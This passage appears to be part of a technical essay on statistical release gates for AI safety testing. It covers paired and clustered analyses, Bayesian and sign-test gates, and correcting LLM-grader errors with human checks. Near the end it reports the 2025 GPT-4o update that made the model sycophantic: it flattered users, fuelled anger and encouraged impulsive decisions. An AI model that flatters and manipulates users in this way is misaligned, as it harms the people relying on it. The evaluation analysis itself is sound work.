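B is better if $r$ is above one half. The probability of this equals the chance of getting at most seven heads in nine tosses of a fair coin:

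$$P(B\text{ beats }A)=1-\frac{9+1}{512}\approx0.980.$$

For the expected loss, $v-u=(u+v)(1-2r)$, so the average splits into two factors:

$$E[\max(v-u,0)]=\frac{10}{204}\left(\frac{10}{512}-2\cdot\frac{8}{10}\cdot\frac{11}{1024}\right)\approx0.00011.$$

The first term in brackets is the probability that $r$ is below one half, and the second is twice the average of $r$ over that region. The expected loss of shipping B is therefore about 0.011 points, compared with 0.077 when the developer ignored the matching.

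How much pairing helps depends on how many failures the variants share.

| Items both variants fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Probability that B beats A | Expected loss of shipping B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 91.6% | 0.084 points |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 98.0% | 0.011 points |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 99.2% | 0.004 points |

When two variants share no failures, the paired analysis gives a result close to the unpaired one. Two fine-tunes of the same model will usually share many failures, so a developer should keep the result for each item, not only the totals.

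Pairing doesn't help the developer decide whether B meets a safety bar, and the Dirichlet prior can hinder that decision. It implies a Beta(2, 2) prior for each variant's pass rate, which adds two imaginary failures instead of one. This alone lowers B's probability of meeting a 95% bar from 88% to 80%. The developer should use the Dirichlet prior for the comparison and a separate prior, chosen in advance, for the bar.

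Bowyer and colleagues use the Dirichlet update for a different two-by-two table, which records true and false positives. In their paired model, each variant has a hidden, normally distributed score on every item and passes the item if the score is above zero. The two variants' scores on an item are correlated, and the prior favours a positive correlation. Each pass rate still has a uniform prior, but the developer has to fit the model by importance sampling.

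Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons among five open-weight models on four benchmarks and found that an unpaired test would typically have needed 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. In the running example, the correlation between the variants' results is 0.57, and an unpaired test would need about 2.2 times as many items.

Kotawala also found that a shortcut for planning paired tests can give too few items. The shortcut takes the number of items per model that common sample-size calculators give for unpaired tests and multiplies it by one minus the correlation. For pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 items with three of the five tools and formulas compared, but the correct number is 1,028.

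### Clustered and paired at once

Most safety tests have both kinds of dependence. The comparison then depends on how strongly the *differences* between the variants cluster, which can be more or less strongly than the results themselves. If the same scenarios are hard for both A and B, the difficulty cancels out and the differences may hardly cluster. If B's training fixed failures in only one type of scenario, the differences will cluster strongly.

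If the differences in the running example also have an ICC of 0.2, dividing the four paired counts by 2.8 gives the last row of this table.

| Analysis | Probability that B beats A | Expected loss of shipping B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items, unpaired | 92% | 0.077 points |
| Clustered items, unpaired | 78% | 0.47 points |
| Independent items, paired | 98% | 0.011 points |
| Clustered items, paired | 86% | 0.21 points |

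Pairing recovers more than half of what clustering added to the expected loss, but not enough for the rule to stop.

Kotawala measured how differences cluster on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, by comparing neighbouring models in the top ten of a public leaderboard. The median intraclass correlation (ICC) of the differences was only 0.001, but because each subject has about 860 questions, even that nearly doubled the variance. One pair of models was 6.6 points apart, mostly because of certain subjects. Their differences had an ICC of 0.036, which multiplied the variance by 31.5 (the design effect). Detecting that gap reliably would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, more than the benchmark has.

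The number of neighbouring pairs of models that the benchmark was too small to separate reliably rose from four to six, out of nine. This count depends heavily on how the questions are grouped. It was five when Kotawala split each subject in half and nine when the questions were grouped into four levels of difficulty. The difficulty grouping is the least convincing because it sorts questions by how the same ten models did on them.

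### Sampled items and fixed items

Whether to treat subjects as clusters depends on how they were chosen. Clustering adds uncertainty when the groups are a sample from a larger set, as 24 scenarios are a sample of all possible misuse. If a developer covers all 16 of its policy areas, the areas aren't a sample. Differences between them are part of what the test measures, and only the scenarios within each area are sampled.

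Miller treats a test's questions as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. Kotawala points out that without this assumption, the gap between two models on these items is a fixed quantity, so no hypothesis test is necessary. In the running example, if each variant always gives the same answer to the same prompt, B is exactly three points better on the 200 items, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the grader scored the answers correctly.

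If a model's answers vary between runs, its pass rate on a fixed set of items is uncertain, but the developer can reduce that uncertainty as much as it likes by repeating the items. That is enough when a contract or regulator specifies the exact items, but not when the decision depends on how the model handles new prompts, which NIST calls generalized accuracy to distinguish it from benchmark accuracy.

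A simulation by Pilditch shows that an interval for one of these quantities can miss the other too often. Each simulated test had 20, 50 or 100 items with ten answers per item, and the items' pass rates varied around a known population rate. The 94% intervals from optstop's model contained that rate only about 80% of the time. A beta-binomial model did no better, even though the data came from a beta-binomial process.

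A mismatch between two pass rates accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Optstop's interval is for the average pass rate of the items it tested, but the simulation seems to have checked it against the rate in the whole population. With these settings, half of the variance comes from which items were in the test and half from the randomness of the answers. An interval that allows only for the randomness of the answers should have about 82% coverage. The intervals averaged 7 points in width, as expected under this explanation, whereas intervals for the population rate would have needed to be about 10 points wide. This explanation is simpler than Pilditch's, which attributes the shortfall to small samples and to the fact that the model estimates the population rate only indirectly.

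A developer who stops testing when optstop gives a five-point interval may therefore have an interval of about seven points for the rate they care about, and more repeats per item would make the mismatch worse. With one answer per item, the data barely separate differences between items from randomness in the answers, so the statistical model's interval depends more on the prior.

Even a correct interval for the population rate assumes that the items are a random sample. In practice, people write the scenarios they can think of, and a clustered analysis can't correct for kinds of misuse that nobody thought of.

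### Long runs without a failure

Possible correlation also limits what a developer can conclude from a test with no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference, which uses worst-case priors, to tests that may not be independent. Its model has two unknowns, the failure rate $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. The correlation between successive results is $(\lambda-x)/(1-x)$, so results are independent when $\lambda=x$ and all the same when $\lambda=1$.

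A system whose results are perfectly correlated ($\lambda=1$) passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $1-x$, however large $n$ is. A system with independent results and a very low failure rate $g$ does so with probability $(1-g)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. After a long enough run of passes, the least favourable explanation is therefore that the system isn't quite good enough and its results are perfectly correlated.

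With independent results, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1% needs 83 passes to be 95% confident that it is below 1%. Now suppose the assessor also gives a probability of 2% to the results being positively correlated. With $q$ for the initial confidence, $u$ for the 1% limit and $t$ for the probability of correlation, the worst-case confidence after $n$ passes is

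$$\frac{q(1-g)^n}{q(1-g)^n+(1-q-t)(1-u)^n+t(1-u)}.$$

The variant now needs 130 passes. Confidence peaks at about 96.6% after around 360 passes, then falls below 95% again after about 870.

If the system might be free of faults, as a simple reactor shutdown system might be, confidence levels off below 100% and never declines. Salako and Zhao don't think autonomous vehicles, which rely on imperfect machine learning, could be fault-free, and a fault-free language model seems no more plausible.

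Oddly, a few failures can remove the ceiling on the assessor's confidence. Results that include both passes and failures can't be perfectly correlated, so further passes can bring the assessor close to certainty. This takes much more testing, and even more if the failures are consecutive. In some of these cases, a very long test makes it nearly harmless to assume that the items are independent.

The model fits language models imperfectly, because it links each result to the one before, whereas a safety test usually runs every prompt in a fresh conversation. But two of Salako and Zhao's explanations for a misleading run of passes apply directly. The test cases may all be unusually easy, or the grader may be missing failures. Running a thousand more prompts from the same source can't rule out either one. The developer can instead check the grader on answers already known to be unsafe, and ask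 people who didn't write the original scenarios to write new ones.

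## How often would such a rule still ship the worse variant?

A developer can ship the worse variant by chance, even if the test items are representative and the grader makes no mistakes. How often this happens depends on the *release gate*, the rule for deciding from test results whether to ship, hold or reject a variant.

The simplest gates compare observed scores with fixed thresholds. Maiorano (2026) describes one for a conversational marketing assistant in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*. The gate promotes a new build if it meets five targets, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%. It rolls the build back if any score falls below 70% of its target, and otherwise holds it for engineers to examine. The rollback threshold for safety is therefore 66.5%, so a build that failed 30% of its safety items would be held rather than rolled back. Over 38 runs of 59 to 133 scenarios,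 the gate rolled back two builds.

A gate like this applies the same threshold however many test items a score is based on. A variant with a true pass rate of 94% should fail a 95% threshold, but by chance it scores at least 95% in 34% of tests with 200 items and 44% of tests with 100.

The table compares that threshold with three other gates. A has a true pass rate of 94% and B has one of 97%. Each answers 200 independent items, and the developer looks at the results once, at the end. The second gate uses a uniform prior and a cost ratio of 20:1.

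| What the gate approves | Approves A (94%) | Approves B (97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any variant with an observed pass rate of at least 95% | 34% | 96% |
| Any variant with at least a 95.2% probability of meeting a 95% safety bar | 0.6% | 28% |
| Whichever variant passes more items | 5.5% | 91% |
| The variant that passes more items, if its expected loss is below 0.1 points | 0.3% | 57% |

The expected-loss rule almost never ships A here, but it requires more items in about 43% of tests. A three-point gap is also large for two checkpoints of one model. If the true pass rates were 96% and 97%, shipping whichever variant passed more items would pick the worse one about a quarter of the time, though that mistake would lower the pass rate by only one point.

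### A posterior-based gate on simulated releases

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, tested a Bayesian gate that their consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's own documents. Each group of items gets a Beta posterior, starting from a uniform prior, and the gate combines these into an overall pass rate for each version. It then calculates the probability that the new version is more than three points worse than the current one:

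$$\rho=P(\theta_{\text{new}}<\theta_{\text{current}}-0.03\mid\text{data}).$$

The gate blocks the new version if $\rho$ is at least 80%. If $\rho$ is lower but still at least 50% (40% under a stricter profile), the gate sends the version to a person for review. Otherwise, it promotes the version.

In the simulation, the test was 50% general items, 30% specialised and 20% critical. The current version passed 90% of the general items, 85% of the specialised ones and 80% of the critical ones. The new version's pass rates were either all five points lower, all the same or all five points higher. Zeloni and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated comparisons for each of these cases at each test size. Their "naive" gate promoted the new version unless its observed pass rate was more than three points below the current one's. The table shows how often that gate and the Bayesian gate, set to its stricter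 profile, promoted the new version.

| Items | Worse: naive | Worse: Bayesian | Same: naive | Same: Bayesian | Better: naive | Better: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 67.9% | 60.7% | 89.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 76.6% | 70.0% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

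With 50 items or fewer, the Bayesian gate promoted about a third of the versions that were five points worse, blocked only 20% to 36% of them, and held the remainder for reviewers. The final error rate therefore also depends on how well the reviewers judge those versions. The gate also held or blocked 24% to 49% of the unchanged versions.

The improvement over the naive gate seems to come mostly from being stricter, not from using a posterior. With a flat prior, $\rho$ is below 50% roughly when the observed drop is less than three points, which is the naive rule. This explains why the gate's default profile promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, no better than the naive gate. With 200 items, lowering the limit to 40% is about the same as allowing an observed drop of two points instead of three, so a naive gate with a two-point allowance should do about as well.

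A three-point allowance is also far too generous for a safety test with few failures. Suppose B is the current model and A is its proposed replacement. A failed twice as many items as B, but $\rho$ is only about 49%, so the default profile would promote A. Zeloni and colleagues do treat the allowance as a per-client setting. The simulated gate also estimated $\rho$ from just 121 random draws, so the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points when $\rho$ is near the 40% limit. More draws would reduce that error and take almost no extra compute.

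The gate treats the two versions' results as independent even when both answer the same items. This overstates the uncertainty in the difference and pulls $\rho$ towards 50%, which sends more good versions to review but also makes the gate less likely to block a bad one. Zeloni and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call the assumption conservative on the grounds that it errs towards review and blocking. Clustered items have the opposite effect, pushing $\rho$ towards 0 or 100%. The simulation doesn't test either problem, because it generated every result independently. The gate's builders also ran the simulation themselves, on artificial data with pass rates well below those of most safety tests.

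### Gates based on significance tests

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) used a group-sequential test to compare 1,000 pairs of leading vision-language models. The test found a significant difference for 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. But the sequential test could continue to about 14,400 items, so close pairs got up to 12 times as much data. Pairs more than two points apart usually needed less than 40% of the items, while those within 1.2 points typically needed all of them. Arviv and colleagues didn't report how often the declared winner was the wrong model. They first checked the results after 600 items, more than many safety tests have in total.

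A paired test can do more with 200 items. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small language model in rounds to predict what short programs print, and compared each new version with its predecessor on the same 889 items. The gate was an exact *sign test*, which looks only at the items where the two versions disagree. If the new version wins $w$ of those items and loses $l$, the p-value is

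$$P(\text{at least } w \text{ heads in } w+l \text{ tosses of a fair coin}).$$

The new version passes if the p-value is below 5%. In the paired version of the running example, B wins seven items and loses one, so the p-value is 3.5% and B passes. With one more loss, the p-value would be 9.0% and B would fail. If the true disagreement rates match those in the example, B passes as a replacement for A in about 57% of 200-item tests, and A passes as a replacement for B in fewer than 1 in 100,000.

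Schröder's training loop had its own, looser gate, which accepted any version with a net gain on a separate set of 400 items. In one series of experiments, it accepted 12 new versions, one of which answered ten fewer of the 889 exam items than the version it replaced.

The sign test assumes independent items, but Schröder generated the 889 items from 25 templates. In a later series, all 12 new versions passed the sign test, but when clustering by template was taken into account, the third-round improvement was clear in only one of four runs.

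The number of bad variants that get through also depends on how many there were to begin with. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) describes a hypothetical training run with 500 checkpoints, only ten of which are acceptable. The developer runs 12 tests and approves only checkpoints that pass all of them. On each test, 30% of the bad checkpoints and 95% of the good ones pass. If the hidden scores behind the tests have a correlation of 0.2, about 94% of the approved checkpoints are good. If the correlation is 0.4, only 62% are, and the expected number of bad approvals rises from 0.4 to 4.3. Adding tests can restore reliability, but each one also rejects some good checkpoints. In another example, reaching 99% reliability at a correlation of 0.3 takes 74 tests, and 70% of the good checkpoints fail at least one of them.

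### What a fallible grader does to the score

All of these error rates assume that the verdicts are correct. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the grader passes a safe answer and $q_0$ the probability that it fails an unsafe one. A variant with true pass rate $\theta$ gives a safe answer with probability $\theta$ and an unsafe one with probability $1-\theta$, so its observed pass rate will on average be

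$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose the grader passes 98% of safe answers and 10% of unsafe ones. The observed rates are then

$$0.94\times0.98+0.06\times0.10=92.7\%\ \text{for A},\qquad 0.97\times0.98+0.03\times0.10=95.4\%\ \text{for B}.$$

The grader's errors lower both variants' measured pass rates and shrink B's lead from 3.0 to 2.6 points. About 40% of B's apparent failures are safe answers that the grader wrongly failed.

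If the grader passes only 95% of B's safe answers, B's observed rate falls to 92.5%, below A's. Such a difference in grading errors between variants is plausible because a strict grader like Anthropic's can flag harmless answers for containing procedural detail, and a variant trained to give careful partial answers could be wrongly flagged more often than one that refuses.

More items would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. With 100,000 items per variant, the posterior probability that A is safer would typically be about 99%, and the expected loss from shipping A would be far below the tolerance.

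*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two model graders scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both graders were much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's.

Bad graders can be hard to spot from their output. Zeloni and colleagues tested a cheap grader, GPT-4.1 nano, on 1,200 answers. Its verdicts were always in the right format and came with plausible explanations. But given one answer supported by the source documents and one unsupported, it would score the supported answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stronger GPT-4o would do so 78% of the time, though its performance varied a lot between subjects.

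### Correcting the score with human checks

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can solve the formula for the observed pass rate to recover the true one:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For A, it gives $(0.927-0.10)/0.88$, or 94%. In practice the developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by having people check some of the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

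$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers the grader scored, and people found $m_1$ safe and $m_0$ unsafe answers among those they checked. Scoring more answers with the grader shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human checks, so they limit precision however many answers the grader scores.

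For variant B, suppose people check 200 randomly chosen answers and the grader passes 98% of safe answers. With unlimited automatically graded items, the corrected pass rate has a standard error of about 1.18 points, compared with 1.21 points from the 200 human verdicts alone. The automatic grading therefore adds almost nothing under this correction. For a variant with a true pass rate of 99%, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human verdicts alone, because the grader's false alarms would outnumber the real failures.

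Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human verdicts alone. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same checks. It starts from the share of checked answers that people found safe, and adjusts it if the grader's pass rate on those answers differs from its pass rate on the whole test:

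$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{checked}}+\lambda(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{checked}}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate depends on the grader. With the best weight for B, about 0.58, the standard error falls to 0.84 points. The 200 checks then give about the same precision as 400 human-graded answers.

The number of human checks also limits the expected-loss rule. If people check 50 answers from each variant, the expected loss of shipping B stays at roughly 0.36 points under the Rogan-Gladen correction and 0.16 under prediction-powered inference, even with unlimited graded items. Both exceed the 0.1-point tolerance, but with 200 checks per variant they fall within it. These figures use a normal approximation. A developer who calculates the posterior by simulation can include the uncertainty from limited checks by giving $q_0$ and $q_1$ their own Beta distributions.

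### Why each variant needs its own checks

Reusing one variant's grader error rates for all of them can leave the variants in the wrong order. If the grader passes 98% of A's safe answers and 95% of B's, using A's error rates for both gives corrected pass rates of 94.0% for A and 93.7% for B. A still wrongly ranks above B, and the false gap is slightly larger than before, because the correction divides it by $q_0+q_1-1$, or 0.88.

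A less accurate grader makes this divisor smaller and the error larger. In Fiedler's biology example, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate checks for each model got the order right but put Gemma 13 to 15 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting $q_0+q_1-1$ for each model, and the difference between models, with intervals for both. This reporting can still miss a problem. On maths questions, neither grader's accuracy differed clearly between the two models, but the shared correction still found a significant gap between them when they were almost exactly tied.

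For a release decision, the safest plan is to have people check a random sample of each variant's answers without knowing which variant wrote them. The developer can improve on a simple random sample by using the grader's scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend sorting the answers into groups by score, checking the same fraction of each group, and weighting each group's average human rating by the group's size. In their main comparisons with ten groups, adding the best linear correction to this method reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%.

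Checking some groups more heavily can help, but it is riskier. In the running example, only about three in 1,000 of B's answers that the grader passes are unsafe. A developer who checked 140 of those answers would find no unsafe ones about 64% of the time, and might conclude that the grader never misses a failure. Liu and colleagues found that uneven checking increased the error when the grader's confidence obscured real variation in the human verdicts. They also found that more accurate scores for individual systems didn't always help to pick the best one.

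### Dividing the budget between graders

Suppose a model grades an answer for 20 cents and a person does it for $20. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of the answers should also go to the expensive grader. If $v$ is the variance of the expensive grader's verdicts, $e$ is the mean squared difference between the two graders' verdicts, and the costs are $c_{\text{cheap}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$, the best share is

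$$\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{exp}}}\cdot\frac{e}{v-e}}.$$

For pass/fail verdicts, $e$ is the cheap grader's error rate. With B's true pass rate at 97%, $v$ is 0.0291. The grader that passes 98% of safe answers and 10% of unsafe ones misgrades 2.24% of B's answers, so people should check about 18% of the answers. For the same money, this lowers the variance by only about 14% compared with human grading alone, even though a human verdict costs 100 times as much as the grader's.

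If the grader passes only 95% of B's safe answers, its error rate is 5.2%. That is larger than $v$, so the formula no longer applies and the developer should have people grade every answer. A grader can be right about 95% of the time and still be useless for this purpose, since one that passed every answer would be right 97% of the time. This assumes that the estimate gives the grader's verdicts full weight. With a smaller weight, as in prediction-powered inference, a weak grader can still help a little.

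The savings can be larger where pass rates are closer to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, and reached one target level of precision with about 40% of the usual budget. Their expensive grader was itself a model, and the cheap grader was trained to imitate it using other comparisons.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a quick way to check whether an existing budget is well divided between cheap scores and expensive labels. The total variance is roughly $a/n+b/m$ for $n$ scores and $m$ labels, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the labels' share of it equals their share of the spending. The paper used 1,000 scores and 50 labels, with each label costing about 16 times as much as a score. The labels took about 44% of the money but caused about 90% of the variance, so more of the budget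 should have gone to labels. The rule also gives a larger share to labels when several models share them, but then the developer is again assuming that the grader treats every model alike.

Another option is to have several graders judge the same answer. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, show that when a very low error rate is required, two well-chosen graders are almost as good as any larger set. One should be especially good at confirming safe answers and the other at confirming unsafe ones, and the developer switches between them as the evidence shifts. The result depends on knowing each grader's accuracy and on each new verdict being independent evidence. But if both graders miss the same kind of harm, asking them again won't reveal it.

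### When the test doesn't match real use

Even if every answer is graded correctly, the rule can still favour the worse variant when the test's mix of prompts differs from real use. Suppose A gives safe answers to 94% of both single questions and long conversations, while B does so for 99% of single questions but only 87% of long conversations. If long conversations make up a sixth of the test but half of real use, B scores 97% on the test, ahead of A, but its true pass rate is 93%, so A is safer.

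The developer can fix this by weighting the results by real use, as long as the test includes enough long conversations. Weighting can't correct for kinds of use that the test leaves out. If the test misses 10% of real use and B leads A by three points on the rest, B is still the worse variant overall when it trails A by more than 27 points on the missing 10%.

The way a developer collects test items can also favour new variants. Schröder's exam consisted of 889 items that the original model had failed four times in a row. On that exam, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131 after the first round of training. On a fresh exam without this selection, the average score rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Similarly, a safety test built from the current model's past failures will make almost any replacement look safer, because it leaves out the prompts that only the replacement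 fails.

A gate's decision sometimes depends on a single measurement. Both builds that Maiorano's gate rolled back failed because they didn't cite enough evidence for their answers. Without the target for cited evidence, the gate would have promoted both.

OpenAI had no such measurement for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on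 the user results and began to reverse it on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The trial also used those ratings to judge the model, so a more sycophantic model could score better. The existing safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a higher pass rate on them would not have been evidence about flattery.

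The testers' doubts were the only warning, and a rule based on pass counts doesn't use them. A developer could include them as a probability that the variant has a serious problem the test doesn't measure. If shipping a variant with such a problem is 20 times as bad as holding back a good one, a probability of 5% is enough to hold a release. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over testers' concerns, even when the measured results look good.
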